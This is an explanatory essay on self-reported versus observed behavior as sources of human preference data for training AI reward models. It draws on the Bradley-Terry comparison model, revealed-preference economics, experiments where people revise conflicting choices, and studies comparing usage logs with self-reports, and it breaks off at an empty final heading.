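# Self-report and observed behavior as sources of human preference data for AI

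## Four ways to learn what people want from an AI system

Preference data are records of human judgments or choices that developers use to train or evaluate an AI system. Developers need them because much of what an assistant does can't be checked against a correct answer. A program can check a sum, but Lambert's lecture on training language models, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, gives examples that no program can settle, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. Developers have to learn the answers from people, through self-report or observed behavior, and these two sources often disagree. Self-report, which economists call stated preference, is what a person says they want, value or did, in a rating, a survey, an interview or a written instruction. Observed behavior, or revealed preference, is what a person does, such as choosing, clicking, continuing or returning,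 taken as evidence of what they want.

Suppose someone talks with an assistant for three hours, until two in the morning, and gives the conversation five stars. A week later, the same person calls it a waste of time. The developer now has a session log, a rating and a complaint for the same conversation. Whichever one the developer trains on, training will push the assistant toward conversations that do well by that measure.

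### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers usually use preference data to train a reward model, a second model that scores the assistant's outputs. Those scores then guide the assistant's further training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method. The assistant writes two responses to one prompt, a person picks the better one, and the developer stores the prompt with the chosen and rejected responses. The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The developer trains it on many of these human comparisons until chosen responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones.

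The link between numbers and choices comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training estimates these gaps from people's choices. The penalty for each stored comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's choice. If the network put A ahead by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when they chose B. If 100 people judged the same pair and 73 chose A, the gap with the lowest total penalty would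 be almost exactly 1.

The formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so rewards of 4 and 3 give the same predictions as rewards of 104 and 103. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises developers to test a reward model on comparisons that were not in its training data, and not to read its raw score as an absolute amount of value. The late-night user's judgment, "a waste of time," compares the conversation with sleep or a book, neither of which was ever one of the two responses on the screen. A reward model trained only on pairs of replies can rank replies, but it has no information about whether the person should have been chatting at all.

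The model also rests on assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number can represent them, only the difference in reward matters, and each comparison is independent of the others, regardless of who made it. The guide adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. Lambert's lecture lists more problems, including that preferences drift during and after labeling and change with the framing of the question.

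This kind of drift distorts the reward model. Suppose a user chatting at 1 a.m. prefers a reply that opens a new topic to one that wraps up for the night, but a week later prefers the wrap-up. If the developer pools equal numbers of both verdicts, the best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores is zero. The reward model then treats the replies as equally good, which the user never believed. The formula can't determine which verdict to trust, so the developer has to decide before fitting the model.

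### The four methods

In stated ratings, the most familiar source, a person scores a response or answers a survey item about it. Observed choices come from the system's own records of what people picked, how long they stayed and whether they came back. A diary is a self-report that a person writes during or soon after the events it describes. In photo or log elicitation, an interviewer shows people photographs or logs of their own behavior and asks them to explain and judge what they see.

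These methods differ in whether anyone asks the person for a judgment and whether the record was made at the time of the event or later.

| Method | Does someone ask for a judgment? | When does the record arise? | The late-night user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rating | Yes | At the time, or later in a survey | Five stars at 2 a.m.; "a waste of time" a week later |
| Observed choice | No | At the time | A three-hour session in the log |
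| Diary | Yes | At the time or soon after | An entry over breakfast about a short night |
| Photo or log elicitation | Yes | Later, with a record from the time at hand | A judgment given while rereading the transcript |

The user's five-star rating and later complaint both belong in the first row because both are things the user said. The user knew different things when giving each one. At two in the morning, the conversation was fresh, but the tired day that followed had not happened yet. A week later, the user knew how tiring that day had been but had probably forgotten most of what the assistant wrote. Log elicitation is meant to combine both kinds of knowledge in one judgment by showing people the details again after they have experienced the consequences.

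The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply fits the table poorly. Pressing it is behavior during ordinary use, and most chatbots make it optional, but it also expresses a judgment. A thumbs-up is therefore a hybrid, a self-report that the person volunteers. The developer gets no judgment from users who don't press the button, and they may have been content, irritated or in a hurry.

A thumbs-up also rates only one response, but the Bradley–Terry formula needs a comparison of two. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) borrows a distinction from psychology: a desire is directed at a single object and has some intensity, while a preference compares alternatives. By that definition, a thumbs-up is closer to a desire. Lambert calls it a single-bit signal and notes that developers have a separate training method for such labels, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which doesn't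 need pairs.

The comparisons used to train most reward models also mix self-report and observed behavior. An annotator chooses the better of two responses, but only because someone asked for a judgment, and does not have to rely on the response afterwards. Annotators can often rate how much better one response is on a five- or eight-point scale. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" for training, so slight and strong preferences count the same.

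### Validity, reliability and the missing log

Researchers need a standard to judge whether one method is better than another. Validity is how well a method measures what its users intend it to. Reliability is how consistently it gives the same answer when repeated under the same conditions. A criterion is an independent measure that researchers use to judge a method's accuracy. If researchers asked the late-night user every Monday how many hours they had spent with the assistant the week before, and the user always said "about five" when the log showed nine, the question would be highly reliable but not very valid. The log would be the criterion for judging the user's answers.

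This check works because "how often did I use it?" is a factual question. The log is an imperfect criterion, since a window can stay open with nobody reading, but it measures the same quantity the question is about. "Was it worth it?" calls for an evaluation, which the log doesn't record. Someone who used the system for nine hours in a week may have done good work or may regret the time. A developer who uses the log to correct the user's evaluation is assuming, without evidence, that time spent measures worth.

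Wording makes evaluations even harder to compare. *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations* (Manski, 2017) discusses a question from the US General Social Survey that asks how likely people think they are to lose their job in the next twelve months: very, fairly, not too, or not at all. The available evidence is that people differ a good deal in how they read such phrases, and one person may read them differently from one topic to the next. Manski's remedy is to ask for a number, in this case a percentage chance. That helps with reports of fact and with forecasts, because an hour or a percentage point is the same size for everyone. Nobody has found an equivalent unit for "worth it", and two users who are equally satisfied may give different star ratings.

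The user's change of mind within a week does not show that the first answer was unreliable, because by then the user had learned about the evening's downsides. A test of reliability would repeat the question without the user learning anything new in between.

The closest thing to a criterion for an evaluation is endorsement on reflection, the judgment a person stands by after seeing the relevant facts, the consequences and their own conflicting answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a demanding version, Richard Arneson's account of "ideally considered" preferences, which are those a person would have after thorough deliberation, fully informed, calm and making no errors of reasoning. The encyclopedia adds that there seems to be no easy way to work out what those preferences would be for an actual person. Experimenters use less demanding tests, such as showing people two of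 their own choices that conflict and asking which one they want to keep.

### Why economists trusted choices, and Sen's objection

Economists also had to choose between self-report and observed behavior, and for much of the twentieth century they chose behavior. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of the consumer based on behavior alone. An economist would observe what a person bought at various prices and incomes, then infer what the person could consistently buy at others. The approach grew out of behaviorism, which sought to explain conduct without reference to mental states. It became a habit in the profession, and Manski recalls that teachers told economics students to believe what people do and discount what they say.

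Recent studies give that habit some support. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) compared the features that participants said mattered to their decisions with the features that statistically accounted for those decisions. People whose decisions depended on very few features still reported relatively more features as relevant. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people stated how much seven attributes of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. People who gave an attribute high priority favored models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but they did not favor responses that scored higher on text-based measures of the same attribute.

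Chen and Zheng did find that specific written requests predicted what people rewarded, although general priorities did not. Length counted for less in the scores of participants who had asked for brevity in their written feedback, even in a previous conversation, and for more in the scores of those who had asked for longer replies. Chen and Zheng call the ratings revealed preferences, but a rating is still something a person says when asked. Their study compares an abstract kind of self-report with a concrete one, and leaves open whether either matches what people do when nobody is asking.

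Choices can also mislead, because people with different aims can make the same choice. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) demonstrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had interpreted this as a preference for fairness. Manski works out the best offer for six kinds of proposer, who combine one of two aims (maximizing their own payoff, or caring equally about both players' payoffs) with one of three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. With $10 to divide, four of the six offer exactly $5. Two of those four care only about their own money and expect the other player to reject a low offer, so an even split alone doesn't show whether a proposer is fair-minded or selfish. A selfish proposer who believes that even an offer of nothing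 has a 50% chance of being accepted offers $2.50.

Likewise, a chat log doesn't show why someone is still typing at two in the morning. They may be enjoying the conversation, they may wrongly believe that the next reply will finally fix the problem, or they may want to stop and be bad at stopping. Any record of behavior fits many combinations of what a person wants and how well they pursue it, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that picking the simplest combination will not reliably find the true one. To infer wants from behavior, an observer has to assume something about how rational the person is. Standard revealed preference theory assumes that people choose rationally. That is often close enough, but the paper notes that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

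Manski's proposers at least pursue what they want, given what they believe. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen went further in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), arguing that choice and preference are different things and can diverge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from his later work, in which a dinner guest named Erna is offered a fruit basket with one apple left. She takes nothing, out of politeness, but would have taken the apple if the basket had also held an orange. This breaks a basic consistency rule of revealed preference theory, under which adding an orange that she doesn't take should not change her choice between the apple and nothing. Her choices are still reasonable, because she would like the apple and also cares about manners. It would be a mistake to conclude from the first basket that she prefers no fruit.

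In the 1977 essay "Rational Fools", Sen criticized economists for expecting a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what ought to happen, and actual choices. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" Sen asks, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006). People act on commitments to others and to principles as well as on their own interest, so an ordering that fits their choices may misrepresent their welfare. Likewise, a developer who fits a reward model with one score per response to people's choices has no guarantee that the scores will also track their interests, their welfare, or their idea of what ought to happen.

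Defenders of revealed preference treat a preference as only a pattern in choices. Economists who want to predict behavior often have good reason to ignore its causes, and a company that wants to forecast how long people will chat can do the same. But a prediction of what people will do doesn't settle what an assistant should do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel grants that behavior is accessible and well-studied data, but he finds no clear reason to give it authority over what AI systems ought to do, since people have preferences for things that harm them. The company's forecast of long sessions would be equally accurate whether users were glad of them or sorry, so an assistant trained to lengthen sessions could produce more of either kind.

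## What people keep when shown their own conflicting choices

To learn whether users are glad or sorry about a long session, a developer has to measure what they endorse on reflection. Economists have done this with gambles. They get a person to give two conflicting answers, show the person both, and see which one the person keeps.

Treating the answer people keep as the better guide means accepting that they sometimes choose what they don't prefer. Kirby Nielsen told Caltech, where Nielsen works, that to economists used to revealed preference it "sounds crazy" for someone else to call a shopper's choice of apples over oranges a mistake. But in the revision experiments, the participants themselves decide whether they chose wrongly.

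### Lottery choices that break a chosen rule

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. They used six standard rules from the theory of choice under risk, including transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that someone who picks A out of A, B and C also picks A when only A and B are on offer. Participants saw each rule as a pattern of colored circles that stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. They could let the rule make a choice for them or make it themselves, and the decision could affect their pay.

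Participants then made 33 choices between actual lotteries, many of them picked because people in earlier studies had broken the rules on them. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had selected. In one example from the paper, the black lottery gives a 20% chance of $10, the gray lottery a 40% chance of $6, and the white lottery a 20% chance of $7. The participant picked black when all three were available, but gray when only black and gray were. White is plainly worse than black, so under the rule this participant had selected, removing it shouldn't have changed the choice. The screen showed the rule beside both choices and explained that following the rule would have led to a different choice. The participant could change either choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

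Nielsen and Rehbeck archived data from 224 laboratory participants and based their main results on 110 of them, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. On average, about 85% of participants selected each rule. Selecting a rule did not make them more likely to follow it. They broke rules they had selected 30% of the time and rules they had declined 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. There were 468 conflicts between a selected rule and a participant's lottery choices. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of these conflicts, dropped the rule in 13%, and changed neither in 37%. In the remaining 3%, they changed both, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

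When people resolved a conflict, they usually decided that their choice was wrong, not the rule. But an observer who treated every broken rule as a mistake would have overruled the participants about half the time. The results varied widely by rule. Participants changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with independence of irrelevant alternatives, but in only 29% of conflicts with the most popular rule, which is to take a lottery that offers better odds at every prize level. They left 49% of conflicts with that rule unresolved.

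When someone leaves a conflict unresolved, it is hard to tell why. They may have made a deliberate exception to the rule, not understood the explanation, or been tired. In a version of the experiment where participants paid $1 to make their own choice instead of using the rule, they left 33% of first conflicts and 65% of last conflicts unresolved.

### Retirement plans, reconsidered

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports a study that showed people conflicts between their own choices without stating any rule. The study asked 596 Cornell students to imagine being 35 and 50 and make hypothetical investment choices at each age. The payoff was the amount they could spend each year from age 65 on, with no other money to live on. Each student saw the same underlying choices in several formats.

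For example, two of the plans carry the same 50% chance that the investments do badly by age 50. In one of the sets of amounts the students saw, the investor then takes an even gamble between $108,000 and $52,000 a year under either plan. If the investments do well, the cautious plan locks in $150,000, and the bold plan gives the investor an even gamble between $225,000 and $108,000.

One screen shows these plans in two stages, as just described. Another shows only the final odds:

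| Yearly spending | Cautious plan | Bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| $225,000 | – | 25% |
| $150,000 | 50% | – |
| $108,000 | 25% | 50% |
| $52,000 | 25% | 25% |

The odds and amounts were the same on both screens, but one of the two plans drew 25% of students in the two-stage format and 43% in the other.

Suppose a student picks the cautious plan on the first screen and the bold plan on the second. Later, the program puts both choices on one screen and asks whether the situations are different enough to justify different choices. If the student thinks the choices should match, the program asks which one better represents their preference. The student can pick either plan for both screens, keep the two different choices after all, or swap them. The program then shows the new answers and asks the student to confirm them and give a reason.

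In each session, students did two rounds of this and two rounds on circular choices (A over B, B over C, C over A). A group of 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the process. When shown an inconsistent pair, they made it consistent 46% of the time. Their rate of inconsistency fell from 22.4% of possible cases to 11.0% by the end of the first session. It was 15.1% when they returned and 8.4% at the end. Circular choices fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%.

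The revised answers differed from the first ones mainly in having less noise. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a statistical model that splits each choice into a stable attitude to risk and a random error. The variance of the errors fell by about 70%, while the average attitude to risk did not change systematically. By that estimate, reflection made each student's answers a better measure of that student's attitude to risk.

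One kind of conflict was about as common at the end as at the start, occurring in 14.2% of possible cases compared with 13.9%. Some students chose differently at age 50 depending on whether they had turned down a guaranteed income at 35. Benjamin and colleagues think that giving up that income may matter to some people. Like Sen's dinner guest, whose choice depended on what else was in the fruit basket, these students may have had a reason that the consistency rule does not account for.

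### Revising to please the experimenter

Participants may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers wanted them to. To test for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A." Participants selected these reversed rules only about 10% of the time. When their choices broke a reversed rule they had selected, they were more likely to drop the rule than to change their choices. If they had just been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, they would have treated both kinds of rule alike.

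An online repeat with 500 people gave a less reassuring result. It tested only independence, the rule that someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B should still prefer A when each has the same chance of being replaced by a third lottery.

| Rule in conflict with the choices | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
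| Their reverses, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Reverse of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

Online, people who had selected the reverse of the independence rule changed their choices to fit it exactly as often as others changed theirs to fit independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this to noisier answers online, and note that independence and its reverse had already looked more alike in the laboratory than some other pairs of rules. Still, the online revisions can't be taken as evidence that people endorse independence. People with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36% against 17%), while those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. The lower-scoring group may have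 held the rule more firmly, or may have deferred to it.

Benjamin and colleagues also see a weakness in the laboratory design. A simple rule is attractive when stated alone, and the screen gives people no reason to break it. A reversed rule is too unappealing to provide one. Benjamin and colleagues cite a 1974 experiment in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented arguments on both sides, and participants rated the argument against independence as more compelling.

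As a safeguard, Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that were already consistent, which made up about half of the pairs. Students changed those only 1.9% of the time, so the invitation to reconsider produced few revisions by itself. But this result doesn't rule out pressure from being told about a conflict, because the consistent pairs came with no such message. Benjamin and colleagues concede that the message's wording may have hinted at an error: "In one question you chose" one plan, "but in another" the other. They recommend replacing "but" with "and."

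### Consistency without endorsement

A person can become consistent without getting any closer to what they want. A student who disliked having conflicts pointed out could have removed them all by always choosing the bold plan. Benjamin and colleagues checked for this by comparing the two sessions. If students were only removing conflicts, their final answers in the two sessions should have matched no more often than their first answers did. The first answers matched 68.1% of the time and the final ones 72.2%, with about 49% expected from random choice. The increase is evidence that students were moving toward stable answers, but four percentage points is a small gain for two sessions of work.

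*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) provides evidence that doesn't depend on showing people that their choices conflict. It studied choices in which people don't know the odds. Participants watched videos that explained what would follow from deciding by coin flip, and some then came to see their own choices as mistakes. They were responding to an explanation of consequences, which is closer to the "relevant facts" part of endorsement on reflection than a demand for consistency is.

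### When does reflection end?

Inconsistencies in the Cornell students' choices were still falling after eight rounds, and nobody knows at what level they would have settled. For 46% of revisions, students said they had made a mistake at first, but for 38% they chose "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." The researchers read this second answer as a sign that students had come to understand their preferences better. Taken literally, though, it means that the procedure changed the preferences it was supposed to measure.

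*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) starts from the view that people form preferences in new situations through reflection. It uses a language model to guide them through a dialogue about how an AI system should act. If that view is right, a different dialogue could lead the same person to a different preference, and both preferences could be sincere.

The answer also depends on when someone asks. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes the time of asking in its definition, J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T), where τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at a chosen time T, and D is how far the person endorses τ when judging by those preferences. For the late-night user, T could be the next morning, a week later, or a year later, when something learned that night has helped them get a job. The formula doesn't determine which date to use. The paper mentions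 alternatives, such as requiring endorsement throughout a period, but uses a fixed date for simplicity. A developer who does the same should pick the date before seeing the answers, since it is otherwise easy to pick the one that makes the product look best. A late date also carries the risk that the assistant will have changed the user's preferences by then, and so will be judged by preferences it helped to form.

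People may never be able to rank some options. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) cites a distinction between pairs of options that a person hasn't ranked yet and pairs that the person considers impossible to rank. More reflection can help only with the first kind. The Cornell students could decline to rank options they had chosen in a circle, and did so 160 times. In 46% of these cases they said they didn't know what they preferred, and in 20% they said their circular choices reflected how they really felt. An experiment that forced them to rank the options would have recorded a preference in all 160 cases.

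### Cheaper substitutes

The first Cornell session took students over an hour and paid them $40.25 each, so no developer will do this for every chat. In the full procedure, a developer would show the late-night user the transcript, the five-star rating and the later complaint side by side and ask which judgment the user stands by. The user would need to be able to answer "both," because the conversation may have been excellent but held at a terrible hour. Simpler questions take less time and money, but each leaves something out.

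The simplest method is to ask for a second rating later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again when they open an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. The second time, it also shows them the original exchange. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, about two days apart. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed.

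The drop in trust is weak evidence about chatbots in general. It came from eight people, mostly from conversations about homework, and trust was the only one of five qualities with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). The method captures consequences that an immediate rating can't, but it doesn't establish which of two ratings the person would keep. Gebreegziabher and colleagues say their system doesn't attempt to determine which is correct.

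People who regret a decision wish they had chosen otherwise, but they sometimes regret good decisions that turned out badly. Confidence in one's own choice is a similarly flawed measure. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested it in experiments with more than 4,000 people and found that low confidence often didn't mean that people thought they had chosen badly. Many were unsure whether a gamble would pay off, or found the two options almost equally good. Regret that users volunteer in chatbot conversations also leaves out users who regret a conversation and leave without saying so.

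Researchers have also asked people, including news readers, whether they feel better off. This question covers effects that a rating of one response would miss, such as lost sleep. But it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and few people can say how their evening would have gone without the assistant. The question also leaves out goals other than the person's own welfare. Someone who reads about a war out of a sense of duty may feel worse and still want to have read it.

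Willingness to use a service again is the easiest measure to collect, by asking people or watching who returns. It is also the least direct measure of how they judge what already happened. People go back to tools they dislike because their employer requires it or they have no alternative, and they abandon good ones once the job is done. The late-night user might happily return tomorrow for help with a spreadsheet and still wish last Tuesday's session had ended at eleven.

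To find out how much these gaps matter, a developer could ask a few hundred users the quick questions, then take the same users through the full procedure. The developer could then check which quick answer best predicts the judgment users keep after seeing their conflicting choices.

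## Remembered, recorded and measured behavior

The judgment a user settles on depends partly on what the user believes happened. Someone who thinks they spend an hour a week on late-night chats may approve of them, then reconsider after learning that the real figure is nine hours. A developer can get this information from the user's memory, a diary, or a device that records the behavior as it happens. Digital media use is a good test of memory because phones and apps can log it.

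### Memory and the usage log

Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled 47 studies that had both asked people about their digital media use and logged it. The studies provided 106 effect sizes, each a correlation between self-reported and logged use in one group of people. For the 66 that concerned the amount of use, such as hours per day on a phone, the pooled correlation was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42). This means that reports and logs shared about 14% of their variation (0.38 squared).

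The amounts people reported were usually wrong as well. Parry and colleagues compared the average report with the average log in 49 cases, and the two were within 5% of each other in only three. On average, people reported too much in 23 cases and too little in the other 23, so a developer can't correct such reports by subtracting a standard amount from every answer.

A high correlation doesn't rule out a large average error, and an accurate average doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Suppose three people use a chatbot for 10, 20 and 30 minutes a day:

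| Minutes per day | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average | Correlation with the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | – |
| Everyone reports an hour too much | 70 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 1 |
| Ana and Chloe give each other's answers | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | −1 |

If everyone adds an hour to their answer, reported times correlate perfectly with measured times, but the reported average is four times too high. The average can also be exactly right while the ranking is backwards, as happens when Ana and Chloe give each other's answers.

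One study in the meta-analysis resembled the case of the added hour. Among its 45 participants, the correlation between reports and logs was 0.87, much higher than usual, but participants reported an average of 73 minutes while the logs showed 4. Their answers would help a developer find the heaviest users but would greatly overstate how much time they spent.

Media use is especially hard to recall, as Parry and colleagues point out. People check a phone for moments at a time, often while doing something else, and frequent, routine behavior leaves few distinct memories. The errors may also depend on the person. Several studies found that accuracy varied with how much people used media, and one linked accuracy to well-being. If unhappy users overestimate their hours more than contented users do, a survey can show a link between long hours and unhappiness even when actual use is unrelated to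 unhappiness.

Logs have faults too, such as counting an app in the background as active use, but Parry and colleagues still consider them the better measure of how much people use a device.

The other 40 effect sizes compared logs with scales of problematic use, which are questionnaires about excessive or harmful use. The pooled correlation was 0.25. This low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that people misremember their use, because a person can have a problem without long hours. Someone may spend five hours a day on a phone for work without trouble, while someone else loses sleep because of 40 minutes of use. Parry and colleagues conclude that these scales measure something other than the amount of use, and they warn researchers against treating a high score as evidence of long hours.

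### A diary and a camera on the same day

A diary leaves people less time to forget. *A validation study of the Eurostat harmonised European time use study* (Harms, Gershuny and colleagues, 2019) tested diaries against wearable devices in a project called CAPTURE-24. The study recruited 148 adults in Oxfordshire, England, and got usable diary and camera records from 131. For one day, participants kept a paper diary divided into ten-minute slots, writing down a main activity and up to three others for each slot in their own words. They also wore a camera that took a picture every 20 to 30 seconds and a wrist sensor that measured movement.

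Within four days, an interviewer went through the pictures with the participant, usually for 50 to 60 minutes, and took notes on what was happening in them. Participants could delete any pictures in private beforehand. The researchers then sorted the diary entries and the pictures into the same activity categories. They did this in two rounds about four months apart, so that one record would not influence how they read the other.

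| Comparison of diary and camera | Result |
|---|---|
| Average daily time across the group | Less than 10% apart for 8 of 10 activities |
| Each person's diary total against their camera total | Statistically significant differences for 4 of 10 activities |
| Each ten-minute slot | Different activity category in 25% of 17,125 slots |

The two records agreed much better about the group as a whole than about what a particular person was doing at a particular time. Harms and colleagues think that people misremembered when activities started and finished, and that these errors canceled out. If one diarist records lunch as starting ten minutes too early and another records it as starting ten minutes too late, the average length of lunch is still right. The person-by-person test also misses errors that cancel out, because it detects only differences that tend in the same direction across the group.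 The figure of four activities out of ten is therefore a poor guide to how inaccurate a typical diary was.

A company could learn a good deal about how much time its users spend on email with an assistant from a few hundred diaries. But if it wanted to adapt the assistant to one user's habits, it would have only that user's diary, and the errors in it would not average out with those of other users.

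Harms and colleagues used the wrist sensor to check both records. The activities in the diaries accounted for 41% of the variation in movement from one time slot to the next, those in the camera records for 44%, and the two together for 45%. The camera is much more expensive to use than the diary, but it added little information about how much people were moving.

Exercise is also the only activity for which Harms and colleagues could compare a later estimate with the diary and camera records. They cite evidence that people report roughly double their actual physical activity on questionnaires. Diaries and cameras differed by 18% on average, a gap that could be due to chance. The questionnaire figure comes from other studies, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that writing exercise down on the same day removes much of the error.

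### Fifty-four minutes of eating, or seventy-two

The only large difference between the two records' averages was in eating, which took 54 minutes a day in one record and 72 in the other. Harms and colleagues are inconsistent about which record had which figure, but their explanation for the difference fits only if the camera record had the lower one.

The records differ because the researchers coded them differently. If someone spends a ten-minute slot at breakfast eating for four minutes and reading email for six, the diarist writes "breakfast" as the main activity and email as a secondary one. The person coding the pictures treats any activity that lasts for three pictures, or about a minute, as a separate episode, then assigns the whole slot to the longest activity. The slot therefore counts as eating in the diary and as email in the camera record. Counting every slot that included any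 eating, even as a secondary activity, gave a third estimate of 115 minutes.

*Developing a Method to Test the Validity* (Kelly, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reports similar mismatches among 14 people in a pilot for the project. The camera records gave an average of 52 minutes a day for hobbies and computing, and the diaries gave 26. For television and other media, the camera records gave 85 minutes and the diaries 101. Kelly and colleagues believe that people who watched programs on a computer wrote down "television," while the coder saw someone using a computer. When they combined the two categories, the averages were 137 minutes in the camera records and 127 in the diaries.

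The camera also recorded more separate activities, 41.1 a day compared with 19.2 in the diaries. Someone who writes "work" for a whole morning leaves out the tea breaks. But in at least one case the diary was more informative. The camera record showed more sleep than the diary for one participant's day, and the diary entry suggests this was because the participant was reading in bed.

The camera record also depended partly on what people said. Participants took the camera off to breastfeed, to write confidential emails or because a partner disliked it, and the interviewer then asked them what they had been doing. When they did two things at once, participants chose which was the main activity. The pictures served mainly to establish what people had done, whereas consumer researchers use photographs to draw out people's reasons and judgments. But the same person supplied the diary and helped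 explain the pictures, so someone who didn't want to admit to an afternoon nap could have hidden it from both records.

### What people say about their own AI use

The same coding problems appear when researchers compare what people say about AI with how they use it. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude assistant, had Claude interview 1,250 professionals about AI in their work, for 10 to 15 minutes each. It reports that 65% of participants described AI's main role as augmentation, in which AI works with the person on a task, and 35% as automation, in which AI does the task directly. In Anthropic's latest analysis of Claude usage at the time, 47% of tasks were augmentation, 49% were automation, and the rest were unclassified.

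The interview figures count people and the usage figures count tasks, so the two can differ even if nobody exaggerates how much of the work they do themselves. Suppose every professional worked together with AI on 55% of their tasks and handed over the other 45%. All of them could truthfully say that AI's main role was augmentation, so augmentation would be 100% in the interview figures and 55% in the usage figures.

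The groups also differed. Anthropic recruited the interviewees through crowdwork platforms, and they may have used other companies' assistants for some of their work, while the usage data came from people using Claude. Chat logs also leave out the work people do after the chat. Someone who asks for a draft and then spends an hour rewriting it will look, in the log, like someone who delegated the writing.

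Anthropic suggests that people may see their use of AI as more collaborative than it is, and some of the interviews support this possibility. All 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of what they made, but one artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas."

A better test compares each person's description with their own logs. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this with 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude. Participants first indicated which roles they used AI in and ranked them by frequency. At least a day later, they uploaded their chat histories to an analysis tool. The histories contained 140,834 messages, dating back to December 2022.

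The tool used a language model to sort personal questions by what the user wanted from the AI. A user who asks "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" wants the AI to judge, which Cheng and colleagues call using the AI as an oracle. A user who instead asks what perspectives people might have on the boundary makes that judgment themselves.

People were much worse at reporting oracle requests than other requests. When an oracle role was among a person's three most-used roles, they had ranked it low or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other roles. General forgetfulness should have affected both kinds of role, so the difference suggests that people either don't notice when they ask for verdicts or don't like to say so.

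The language model's labels are an imperfect criterion, however. Two human experts, choosing from nine labels, agreed with the model 72% and 74% of the time. Most participants (92%) agreed that the report on their use was accurate, but they had sent thousands of messages over several years, and few could have known whether the totals were right. The sample was also selective. Of 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished.

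Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers to logs on a much larger scale, covering about 9,700 Claude users and up to 20 of each person's recent sessions. The published analysis does not check whether people described their own use correctly. Anthropic asked people how much of their work AI could do on its own, and those whose sessions were more automated gave higher estimates. They may have learned what AI can do by delegating to it, or they may have delegated to it because they already thought it was capable.

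Anthropic also found that heavy delegators were about as likely as other users to report that they learned more with AI. This is some evidence against the worry that delegation stops people from learning, but Anthropic notes that skills can erode while people report learning more. A researcher can see from logs how often someone delegates, but would need to test them to find out whether they have learned anything.

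### Developers' sense of speed

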